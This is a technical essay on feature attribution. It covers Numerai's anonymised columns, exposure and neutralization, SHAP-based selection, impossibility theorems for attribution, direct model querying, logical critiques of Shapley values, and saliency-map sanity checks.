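The contest had 310 columns when entrants began discussing the diagnostics described below. Numerai's *super massive data release deep dive* announced an increase to 1,050, and version 4.2 had 2,131. Version 5.0 changed which stocks were included in July 2024. In October 2025, Numerai's *v5.1 Dataset* (2025) added 186 columns called "Faith", and version 5.2 added 186 similar ones that December. Numerai's *NumerCon 2026* attributes Faith to an 8-billion-parameter language model, trained on more than a million articles, that turns news into predictive signals. Even the fund may have no ordinary name for such a column. Version 5.3 later added 807 more columns.

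Version 6.0, released on October 16, 2026, was a bigger change. Numerai's *v6.0 Dataset* (2026) describes a table with 1,040 columns and real stock identifiers, shared with Signals, a sister contest in which entrants bring their own data. Before that, each stock had a new code in every era, so entrants couldn't follow a company over time, and Numerai didn't disclose dates.

| Part of version 6.0 | Columns | What Numerai reveals |
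|---|---|---|
| Stock and date | not counted | Ticker, country code and calendar date |
| Numeric columns from Signals | 22 | Descriptive names and unbinned values |
| Country | 1 | The country, as text |
| New numeric columns | 1,017 | Bins 0 to 4 and a general account of the kinds of data used |

The named columns include momentum, volatility, dividend yield and the relative strength index (RSI), which traders use to judge whether a stock has risen or fallen too far. Numerai's *Data* page for Signals explains how to read their names. For the other 1,017 columns (98% of the total), the documentation gives price-earnings ratios, short interest and analyst ratings as examples but doesn't match them to columns. The stocks and dates are now public, but the definitions and original values of nearly all the columns are not.

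### Feature exposure

The entrants' main diagnostic is feature exposure, which requires only the predictions and the columns. The exposure $e_j$ to column $j$ is the rank correlation between the model's predictions and the values in that column. Entrants usually summarise the exposures in two ways:

$$\max_j |e_j|\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}e_j^2}.$$

The first measure gives the largest single exposure, and the second gives a typical one. Numerai recommends watching the maximum because an average can hide one large exposure among many small ones.

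Exposure describes a model's predictions, not the function that produced them. Models A and B from the three-column example make the same predictions on every real row, so both have exposures of about 0.89 to each of the two copies and 0.45 to column 3. Model A ignores the second copy, but its exposure to that copy is as high as its exposure to the first. Exposure resembles a conditional Shapley value in this respect.

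It can also miss a column that the model uses heavily. Suppose two independent columns are spread evenly over bins 0 to 4, and the model returns $(x_1-2)(x_2-2)$. A high value in column 1 raises the prediction when column 2 is high and lowers it by the same amount when column 2 is low, so the exposure to each column is zero. But at the row (4,4), the prediction is 4 and each column has a marginal Shapley value of 2. If the outcome equals the model's output, shuffling either column raises the expected squared error from 0 to 8.

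### Neutralization

Entrants who find their exposures too high can reduce them by neutralization. They fit a linear regression that predicts the model's own predictions from the columns, then subtract some or all of the fitted values. If $\hat y$ holds the predictions for one era and $X$ the columns,

$$\hat y_{\text{neutral}}=\hat y-p\,Xb,$$

where $b$ holds the regression coefficients and $p$ is the proportion to remove, from 0 to 1. The regression doesn't use the outcomes, so entrants can neutralize predictions about the future. Numerai's code first converts the predictions to ranks and maps them onto a normal distribution. It also treats each era separately, which matters because the correlations between columns change over time.

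An early test appears in *Model Diagnostics*, a post on Numerai's forum by a user called jrb, who fully neutralized the predictions of the contest's example model:

| Validation result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum exposure | 0.2955 | 0.0153 |
| Root-mean-square exposure | 0.0850 | 0.0061 |
| Average correlation with the outcome | 0.0291 | 0.0255 |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.9608 | 1.2436 |

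The Sharpe ratio here is the average per-era correlation divided by its standard deviation across eras. The figures therefore imply that the average fell by about 12% and the standard deviation by about a third, from 0.030 to 0.021. Two eras in which the original model lost money also turned positive.

This result comes from one model on one validation period, using data that Numerai has long since replaced. The post also covers about 80 other models, mostly boosted trees and neural networks, in which a higher maximum exposure tended to go with a lower Sharpe ratio on validation data. Those models differed in other ways too, so the pattern doesn't show that higher exposure caused the lower ratio. When jrb lowered the example model's exposure slightly with a penalty during training, both its correlation and its Sharpe ratio got worse.

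Another entrant objected in *Model Diagnostics* that neutralization improves the correlation of simple models but harms more advanced ones, and advised testing it each time. The harm is plausible because Numerai designs its columns to predict returns, and some of the linear signal is presumably real. Full neutralization removes everything from a purely linear model's predictions. A milder method from the same discussion reduces only the exposures above a chosen limit, such as 0.10, and is meant to leave smaller ones unchanged.

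The gap between a model's ordinary score and its neutralized score shows how much of the past score came from the linear part. Numerai describes the gap as a measure of how much of the model is linear risk and how much is skill, but that reads too much into it, because a linear relationship can last while a complicated one disappears.

Neutralization also complicates attribution. If an analyst keeps the regression coefficients fixed, column $j$'s marginal Shapley value changes from $\phi_j$ to $\phi_j-p\,b_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, before any rescaling. Take model A, $2x_1+x_3$, and skip the conversion to ranks. The standard code resolves the tie between the two copies by giving them equal coefficients, so it subtracts $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and leaves

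$$x_1-x_2.$$

This is zero on every real row, as it should be. But at (1,1,1), column 1 now has a marginal Shapley value of 0.5 and column 2 has −0.5, although the original model never used column 2. To learn what the trees rely on, an entrant should calculate Shapley values before neutralizing.

### Choosing columns with SHAP

The best-documented use of SHAP on the hidden columns is to select which ones to keep. In *Feature Selection with BorutaShap*, the forum user mdo used a program that adds a shuffled copy of every column to the table and trains a model on both. The shuffled copies can't contain any real information, so their SHAP scores show how much credit a column can get by chance. A column gets a "hit" when its score exceeds that of the best shuffled copy. The program repeats this up to 50 times and keeps the columns that get more hits than chance would explain.

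This baseline is useful because the signal is weak. A well-calibrated model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.03 with the outcome explains about 0.09% of the outcome's variance. Shuffling all the columns together would raise the squared error by only about 0.18% of the variance, and permutation importance divides that amount among hundreds of columns. SHAP scores don't use the outcome, so they avoid its noise. But they also give credit to patterns the model has fitted by accident, and the shuffled copies help show how large that credit can be.

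The entrant mdo ran the program on four sets of eras, each containing every fourth era, and combined the results. This left 38 columns, probably out of the 1,050 then available. mdo reported that a model trained on those columns, with 80% neutralization, performed well, but the post includes no comparison with a model trained on all the columns. Numerai later offered the same 38 as its "small" set, which helped entrants whose computers couldn't hold the full table.

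Other entrants had trouble with the method. One found that the standard deviation of a column's importance was often larger than its average. Another noticed that the random split put eras from after the test period into the training data. A third wrote a version that kept the eras in order, but its selections weren't very consistent over time, though this version also sampled the rows at random.

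Similar columns may account for some of the instability. Both mdo's model and Numerai's benchmarks let each tree use a random tenth of the columns. Given two nearly identical columns, a tree can use both about 1% of the time and exactly one about 18% of the time. The trees therefore use whichever one they have, as in model B, and the two columns share the credit. A large group of similar columns could matter a great deal to the model without any one of them consistently beating the best shuffled copy.

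Entrants in Signals have used these methods on columns they built themselves. *7 principles for the top-1% at Numerai Signals* describes how one team used SHAP values and the permutation importance of single columns and clusters to check whether new columns made economic sense. The team found it reassuring that RSI seemed to follow a "sell high, buy low" pattern. Named columns can help a team recognise a result that looks wrong, but a familiar story can also make a chance pattern more convincing.

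### Uses that don't need the names

Attribution succeeds most clearly at detecting when a model relies heavily on a few columns. Suppose a column's correlation with the outcome averages 0.03 across eras, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A model that simply follows this column has a Sharpe ratio of 1. A second model adds up four such columns. If the columns are uncorrelated with each other and their effects vary independently from era to era, the second model's average correlation is 0.06 with the same standard deviation, so its Sharpe ratio is 2. Its maximum exposure is 0.5, compared with 1 for the first model.

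The improvement depends on the effects varying independently. If all four columns stop working at the same time, the standard deviation is also 0.06 and the Sharpe ratio returns to 1, but the maximum exposure is still 0.5. Low exposure therefore doesn't rule out a shared weakness. An entrant can look for one by calculating each column's correlation with the outcome in each era and checking which columns have failed together, but this finds only weaknesses that have already appeared.

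Entrants can also reasonably use SHAP to make a first selection of columns, provided they then retrain with and without the rejected columns and compare the results on later eras. Numerai warns that automated selection is fragile, because the columns that worked most reliably in the training period may be the next to fail.

Entrants can also track scores over time. If a fixed model's average SHAP score for a column changes between eras, the inputs must have changed, because the model hasn't. But when Numerai fills in a column's missing data with 2s, every stock has the same value, so the model can't use that column to tell stocks apart in that era. The column's apparent importance may then jump when real data begin, even if the market hasn't changed. Entrants can spot this by checking whether the column varies within each era.

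None of these scores can be used to predict when the relationship between the columns and future returns will change, causing a model to fail. Exposure and SHAP describe only the model's predictions. Numerai discourages entrants from trying to identify the current market regime and adapt to it because, it says, nobody has shown they can do so in advance. Knowing the column names doesn't solve this either. Numerai knows what all its columns mean, yet with version 3.0 of the Signals data it added newly identified risks to the factors it uses to neutralize Signals predictions.

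The scores don't provide an economic explanation either. A high SHAP score for a hidden column might reflect investors' slow reaction to earnings, a premium for holding risky companies, or an accident of the training period. Whether the pattern will last depends partly on which explanation is right, and the column's bins don't show which one is.

### What tickers and dates make possible

With version 6.0, entrants can now match each row to outside information about the company and compare a hidden column with quantities they calculate themselves. If the column's bins closely follow past price-earnings ratios across thousands of stocks and many dates, it probably measures something similar. Entrants can also do a first check without outside data by comparing the hidden column with the 22 named ones. A close match doesn't identify the column exactly, since several accounting ratios could produce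 nearly the same five bins.

Following a company over time provides other clues. A column that changes mainly after quarterly reports probably uses accounting data, and one that changes every week is more likely to use prices or news. Entrants can also look for leaks by checking whether a column moves before the information it seems to contain became public. Numerai says it takes great care to prevent leaks, and outsiders can now partly check this. Leaks are especially relevant to signals from language models, because a model trained on later articles could add information about later events to earlier rows.

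Entrants can also use the identifiers to describe a model without decoding its inputs. They can average its predictions by industry, or calculate its exposure to named factors such as volatility and momentum. This might show that a model strongly favours low-volatility companies, even if the meanings of all its important columns are hidden. Numerai removes most of these factors from the outcome, so a large exposure to one of them is a reason to examine the model more closely.

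Such matching works because listed companies leave a public record. Entrants had much less outside information to use when the data-science site DrivenData hid what the columns meant in a contest to predict which households were poor. In *Names of feature*, Clare asked whether codes such as "wBXbHZmp" were intentional, and a reply confirmed that the organisers had obscured every column. A column with a high score could record a cause of poverty, such as losing a job, or a sign of it, such as not owning a refrigerator, and an entrant can't look up an anonymous household to find out which.

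## Predicting what a model does when one column changes

A Numerai entrant who sees a high SHAP score for a hidden column may want to know what the model would predict if a stock moved up one bin in that column. A rejected loan applicant may want to know which way to move a column to get a better decision, a task researchers call recourse. An engineer may want to check whether a model responds to something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. These questions are about the trained function, so nobody needs column names to answer them, but Shapley values often aren't enough to answer them.

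For example, suppose a model uses only one column, whose values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The row under study has the value $x=0.1$, and the analyst wants to know how the output would change if that value changed by up to 0.2. The column's marginal Shapley value is the output at $x$ minus the average output.

- One function returns 0 within 0.2 of $x$ and −1.25 everywhere else. Since 80% of the values lie outside that neighbourhood, the average output is −1 and the Shapley value is 1. Yet no change of up to 0.2 has any effect.
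- Another function returns $t-0.1$ at any value $t$ within 0.2 of $x$, and 0 everywhere else. Its average output is 0 and so is its output at $x$, so the Shapley value is 0. Yet the output rises by exactly as much as the column does.

The Shapley value compares the row with the whole range of background data, most of which has no bearing on a small change.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method with two common properties. The first, completeness, is the efficiency axiom under another name: the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data. The second, linearity, is narrower here than in game theory. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single columns, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, then column $j$ must get the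 score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Together, the two properties determine the scores of any such model:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr].$$

Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version, but it would need a different proof.

Integrated gradients, a method often used for neural networks, also has both properties under mild smoothness conditions. It moves in a straight line from a baseline row $x'$ to the row $x$, averages the slope of the output with respect to column $j$ along the way, and multiplies by the distance that column has moved:

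$$\text{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The theorem treats the analyst's question as a hypothesis test. The analyst wants to tell apart two kinds of behaviour near $x$, such as an output that rises with the column and one that falls. Let $\mathcal F_0$ be the models with the first behaviour and $\mathcal F_1$ those with the second. A test $h$ takes the attribution scores and returns the probability that the analyst decides in favour of the second. Its quality depends on two numbers:

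$$\text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl[1-h(\phi(f))\bigr],\qquad \text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the chance of a correct answer for the least favourable model in $\mathcal F_0$, and sensitivity is the corresponding chance for $\mathcal F_1$. An analyst who ignores the scores and flips a coin gets 0.5 on both. One who always chooses the second behaviour gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. For any test that ignores the scores, specificity and sensitivity add up to 1.

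The theorem makes two assumptions. The column must be able to take values outside the neighbourhood in question, and some of the background data must lie there. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include functions that behave in either way near $x$ and follow straight lines farther out. Neural networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, satisfy this if they are large enough, because they can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces. Under these assumptions, every test based on the scores of a complete and linear method satisfies

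$$\text{Spec}+\text{Sens}\le 1.$$

In the worst case, then, the scores are no better than guessing.

The proof obtains any required score by adjusting the function far from $x$. In the one-column example, the function's behaviour is fixed from −0.1 to 0.3. The function continues at a constant level to the right and as a straight line with slope $\beta$ to the left. It is continuous, and $\beta$ controls the Shapley value.

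| Behaviour within 0.2 of $x$ | Shapley value | Slope $\beta$ that gives a value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: $0$ | $0.2025\beta$ | 4.94 |
| Rising: $t-0.1$ | $0.2025\beta+0.02$ | 4.84 |
| Falling: $0.1-t$ | $0.2025\beta-0.02$ | 5.04 |

All three functions can have a score of 1, or any other score. Suppose a test returns "falling" with probability $p$ when the score is 1. It is correct for the falling function with probability $p$ and for the rising function with probability $1-p$, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. With more columns, the proof uses linearity to treat each column the same way.

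The first assumption fails for a column that contains only 0 and 1, because the column has no values beyond the two the analyst is comparing. If the model has no interactions, the column's Shapley value is the effect of switching to the row's value from the other one, multiplied by the share of background rows that have the other value, so the analyst can recover the effect exactly. Numerai's five bins are enough for the assumption to hold. If the analyst asks about moving from bin 2 to bin 3, the model's outputs for bins 0, 1 and 4 can produce any score.

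### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because the theorem doesn't show how often trained models behave this badly. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess endings, proteins in *E. coli* bacteria and the age of abalone) and three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and examined 20 test examples. In the image tests, they treated each pixel as a column and sampled ten pixels at a time.

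To find the correct answers, they ran each network on 20 copies of an example, with one column moved to evenly spaced values up to 10% of its range in either direction. For the recourse task, they checked whether the average output was higher when the column increased or decreased. For the sensitivity task, they checked whether the output varied more across the copies than it did for 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to predict these answers from attribution scores at 40 different cutoffs, using the signed score for recourse and its absolute value for sensitivity.

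SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, three simpler methods sometimes did much better. These were the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the example), SmoothGrad (the average gradient over slightly altered copies of the example) and LIME. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables can be quite simple, so a slope measured at one point still holds some distance away.

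The recourse results are less damaging to SHAP than they look, because the experiment tested a common way of reading SHAP scores and not the best possible one. Even in a linear model, the marginal Shapley value has the opposite sign to the slope wherever the column is below its average, so reading a positive score as "move the column up" would be wrong in about half the rows. But dividing the score by the column's value minus its average would give the slope exactly.

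This may also explain why, for integrated gradients, a baseline of zero generally did worse than a baseline of each column's minimum. In the tabular data, zero was each column's average after rescaling. In a linear model, a column's score is its slope times the difference between its value and the baseline. That difference is never negative when the baseline is the minimum, so the score has the same sign as the slope.

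This objection is weaker against the sensitivity results, because that task used only the size of the score. It doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every way of using the scores, including corrections that account for the row and the background data.

### How much a worst case matters

A defender of SHAP can reply that the theorem relies on models nobody would train. It requires a test to work for every function in a very rich class, and its proof uses functions with steep slopes placed exactly where they cancel out the evidence.

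Bilodeau and colleagues consider functions of the form $f(t)=at^n-t$, where $n$ is at least 2 and $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. If the background values average zero and their $n$th powers average between 1/2 and 1, the Shapley value at $x=1$ has the opposite sign to the slope there for at least 28% of these functions. For example, when $a=1$, $n=2$ and the background values are 0.8 and −0.8 equally often, the output at 1 is 0 and the average output is 0.64, so the Shapley value is −0.64. But the slope at 1 is +1, so raising the column raises the output.

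These functions are much simpler than the networks in the theorem, so complexity isn't the only cause of the problem. But the family and the background values were chosen to make the point, so 28% isn't an estimate for models in general. The experiments are better evidence of what happens in practice, although they cover only fairly small networks.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what an analyst must already know about a model for an explanation to add anything. It compares the functions that fit a known prediction with those that also fit its explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set has a lower Rademacher complexity, meaning it is less able to fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the analyst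 knows that the model's slopes are limited and change gradually.

An explanation can also become informative if it comes with a guarantee about the surrounding region. Günther and colleagues prove that when slopes are limited everywhere, a gradient becomes informative if we also certify how fast it changes within some distance of the row. A score for a single row doesn't include that information.

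Some researchers still use Shapley values to predict the effects of changes. *P$^2$CE* (2026) searches for changes to a row that would reverse an unfavourable decision. To save time, it adds the average prediction, the Shapley values of the columns it has fixed, and the highest Shapley value that each remaining column could have. The total is an estimate of the highest prediction the search could still reach. If it is too low, the method abandons that line of search.

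This can miss a change that works. Suppose the model is $f=x_1x_2$, where both columns are independent coin flips, and the row is (0,1). Column 2 is fixed and has a Shapley value of 1/8. Column 1's highest Shapley value in any row is 3/8, and the average prediction is 1/4, so the estimate is 1/4 + 1/8 + 3/8 = 0.75. But changing column 1 to 1 gives a prediction of 1. The estimate is too low because column 2's Shapley value also rises to 3/8 when column 1 changes. If a favourable decision required 0.9, the search would reject the only change that achieves it.

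### Changing the column and running the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered rows. For a smooth model, the number of runs depends on how steep the function can be. Suppose the output can't change by more than $L$ for each unit of the column, and the analyst wants to detect any difference of at least $\varepsilon$ as the column rises by up to $\delta$. If the output differs by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must also differ at every point less than $\varepsilon/L$ away. Random evaluations are therefore likely to find the difference eventually, and the paper gives their chance of success after $n$ attempts as

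$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n.$$

This is slightly too optimistic if the difference occurs only at the end of the range, because half of the stretch around it then lies outside the range and the 2 disappears from the formula. In that case, with $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the analyst needs 11 random evaluations instead of 5 for a 90% chance of finding the difference. Three evenly spaced evaluations, however, are certain to find it, because every point in the range is within 0.01 of one of them.

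Testing many columns together takes far more evaluations. For ten columns and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random evaluations give a more than 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference occurs only in a corner of the ten-dimensional range, the missing factor of 2 applies once for each column, which raises the number to about 22 million. A regular grid with three values per column would be certain to detect the difference, but would need $3^{10}=59{,}049$ evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case.

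All these figures depend on $L$, which the analyst may not know. If the true limit is ten times higher than assumed, three evaluations can easily miss a narrow peak.

### Tree ensembles are easier to query

Tree ensembles don't strictly meet the theorem's second assumption, because their outputs move in steps and not along sloping lines, but the same construction works with steps. In the one-column example, take two trees with only three splits each. The first returns 0 between −0.1 and 0.2, 1 between 0.2 and 0.3, and −1.3125 elsewhere. The second returns 0, −1 and −1.1875 in the same places. Both have an average output of −1 and a Shapley value of 1 at $x=0.1$. Raising the column to 0.25 increases the first tree's output by 1 and reduces the second's by 1.

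The gradient did better than SHAP in some of the network experiments, but it is useless for trees. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, whether or not the column matters. Integrated gradients fails for the same reason. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient of zero rules out only trees with a threshold exactly at the row, so it is uninformative even for trees of depth three.

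They find that SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because such trees can have leaves small enough to fit any finite set of points without affecting the outputs that determine the SHAP scores. For trees with a fixed maximum depth, SHAP is informative if the set of points is large enough. This second result is of limited help in practice. Its proof uses the fact that the scores reveal the model's average prediction, but knowing that average doesn't help anyone decide which way to move a column. Ensembles are also much deeper than their individual trees, since writing a sum of 1,000 trees of depth 6 as one tree could take a depth of up to 6,000.

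Direct querying works very well for trees. With all other columns fixed, an ensemble's output is a step function of the remaining column. It can change only at the thresholds the trees use for that column, which are stored in the model file. The $m$ different thresholds divide the column's range into $m+1$ intervals, and one evaluation inside each gives the output at every value that isn't itself a threshold. The original prediction already covers one interval, so the analyst needs $m$ more evaluations. For the two trees above, three evaluations reveal the difference that is missing from their Shapley values.

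Unlike the calculation for smooth models, this one requires no assumption about steepness and can't miss a narrow peak. Someone who can run the ensemble but can't open its file can instead try every value the column takes in the data. This misses only steps between values that the data don't contain.

The method works without column names, and even without a meaningful order to a column's values. If an owner has scrambled the codes, raising or lowering a code no longer means anything, but the analyst can still try every code. A binned Numerai column has five values, so four extra evaluations show every other prediction the model could make for a stock if only that column changed. Covering all 1,017 new numeric columns this way would take 4,068 evaluations per stock.

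Single-column queries can still miss joint effects. If a model returns 1 only when two 0/1 columns both equal 1, then in the row (0,0) changing either column alone has no effect, but changing both does. Checking every pair of the 1,017 columns would take more than 8 million further evaluations per stock. Altered rows, like shuffled ones, can also be unrealistic. An applicant who changes one of two near copies will probably change both, so the analyst should change both in the query.

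### Scores for columns that can't affect the prediction

A separate criticism comes from logic. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) starts with sets of columns that guarantee a prediction. A set is sufficient if fixing its columns at the row's values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other columns take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any column makes it insufficient. A column is relevant if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant column is never needed to guarantee the prediction and never belongs to a minimal set of changes that would alter it.

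Marques-Silva and Huang show that Shapley values can rank irrelevant columns above relevant ones. In their example, a decision tree with four 0/1 columns returns 0 for a row of zeros. Columns 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee this result, and changing any one of them alone reverses it. Column 1 is irrelevant but has the highest Shapley value.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with two columns whose four combinations are equally likely.

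| Column 1 | Column 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the row (1,1), column 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of column 2. The average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 when only column 1 is known, 1.25 when only column 2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Column 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. Column 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

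Two queries give the opposite ranking. Changing column 1 alone moves the output from 1 to 1.5, and changing column 2 alone leaves it unchanged. The impossibility theorem doesn't cover this case, because the columns have only two values, but an interaction between them is enough to cause the same kind of error.

The error can have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied eligibility criteria for cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. A trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, so the criteria are like the 0/1 columns here. Column 1 shows that even a value of exactly zero can hide effects that cancel out. Liu and colleagues' conclusions may still be right, but they would need to test the removal of each criterion directly to be sure.

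#### Replies to the logical critique

One reply is that Shapley values have a different purpose. Vidal and Ferry separate attribution, which divides a prediction among columns, from methods that search for a set of columns sufficient to preserve or change it. In the two-column example, the prediction differs from the average by 0.25, and the Shapley values correctly divide that difference between the columns. Column 2 gets credit because knowing its value raises the expected output when column 1 is unknown. This justifies the calculation, but not the common practice of reading the values as a list of what mattered for this row.

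Another reply is that small invented examples may have little to do with real models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant columns can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of 0/1 columns, and Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in continuous functions with limited steepness. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also reports cases from standard datasets. However, it counts every row in which at least one irrelevant column outscores a relevant one, including reversals near the bottom of the ranking that may not mislead anyone.

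The choice of background data matters too. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers whether other definitions of the Shapley value would avoid the problem, and mentions early experiments in which versions with a fixed baseline also had difficulties. In the two-column example, with (0,0) as the only background row, columns 1 and 2 score 0.5 and 1, so the irrelevant column still comes first. With (0,1) instead, they score −0.5 and 0, which is correct. This second background row differs from the row under study only in column 1, so the Shapley calculation amounts to changing that column and querying the model directly.

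The critics want to keep Shapley's formula but change the game it is applied to. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes giving a set of columns the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-column example, column 1 then scores 1 and column 2 scores 0. Under this method, a column scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. But the scores no longer reflect the size of any effect, so they would be the same if changing column 1 moved the output to 1,000 instead of 1.5.

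Checking a guarantee can also be very slow for a complicated model, so *The Explanation Game* (2025) introduces nuSHAP, a program that estimates the new scores and can check guarantees against a sample of rows instead of every possible row. This check can mislead if the sample is the training table. A column with a different value in every row, such as an account number, then appears to guarantee every prediction by itself, because no other row matches on it. Without a heading, an analyst might not recognise the column as an account number.

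Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and MNIST, using the same sampled rows for both. They measured how far the two rankings agreed on the top five columns, on a scale from 0 to 1, and concluded that there was essentially no correlation. But the results were more mixed, with average agreement of 0.84 for the iris flower dataset, about a third for a census dataset and 0 for MNIST. Scores that measure different things can also be expected to disagree, so low agreement doesn't show which is more useful.

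*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, a blog post, argues more broadly that useful methods should not be discarded for having flaws. Its author has usually found that permutation importance, partial dependence plots and SHAP give a coherent picture of a model, but calls this evidence anecdotal. Even if the finding holds widely, it concerns a model's general behaviour. To learn how the prediction for one row responds when one column changes, a user can make the change and run the model.

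## Image networks with an unknown spurious signal

Changing an input and rerunning the model can reveal a spurious signal only if someone knows which change to try. Suppose a network that reads X-rays relies on a text tag that one hospital prints in the corner of its images. Someone who suspects the tag can erase it and see whether the diagnosis changes, but without that suspicion they would have about 89,000 pixels to choose from in a 299-by-299 image. Attribution ought to help by pointing to the part of the image that affects the diagnosis.

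Pixels are unlabelled inputs, and a pixel's position reveals little about its meaning because the same pixel can belong to a bird's beak in one photograph and to the sky in the next. Averaging a Numerai column's scores over many rows makes sense because the column measures the same thing for every stock, but averaging a pixel's scores over many photographs usually doesn't. Researchers therefore draw the scores for each image as a saliency map, and a person interprets the highlighted region.

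Someone reading an attribution map has to infer which property of the highlighted region the network is using. If the map highlights the background, the network may be responding to the snow there, to the background's colour or to how blurred it is, and the map can look the same in all three cases.

### Does the map depend on the network?

People often judged early saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that don't require knowing the correct map. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compares the maps before and after. The other shuffles the training labels, trains a network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't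 explain what the network learned.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last layer that still keeps track of position. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network.

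With integrated gradients, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the original ones. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from a baseline, so a pixel equal to the baseline scores zero whatever the network computes. With a black baseline, the shape of a white digit on a black background appears in the map automatically.

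Later work made these tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, since guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The results also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but the top 10% of image patches in each map overlapped by only 10.9%, about what would be expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites earlier work showing that some similarity scores stay misleadingly high because part of the image's structure survives the randomization.

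Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task.

### Planting a signal

Finding an unsuspected shortcut is one such task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays in five bone-age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a meaningless signal to the training images of one class, such as the hospital tag "MGH" on the hand X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty group. For other networks, the signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

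To check that a network relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score. If $c$ is the operation that adds the signal and $j$ is the class that goes with it, the score is

$$P\bigl(f(c(x))=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\bigr).$$

They added the signal to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction changed to class $j$. They called a network spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

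They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. "Gradient methods" covers the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Maps compared | Tag: gradient methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
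|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on images with the signal, and an ideal map of the signal alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal networks on clean images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal networks on images with the signal | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The comparison with an ideal map represents the case where someone already suspects the signal and chooses images that contain it. The maps located the tag and the stripes fairly well, but not the blur. The blur result is less certain than it looks, because an appendix lists much higher values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison.

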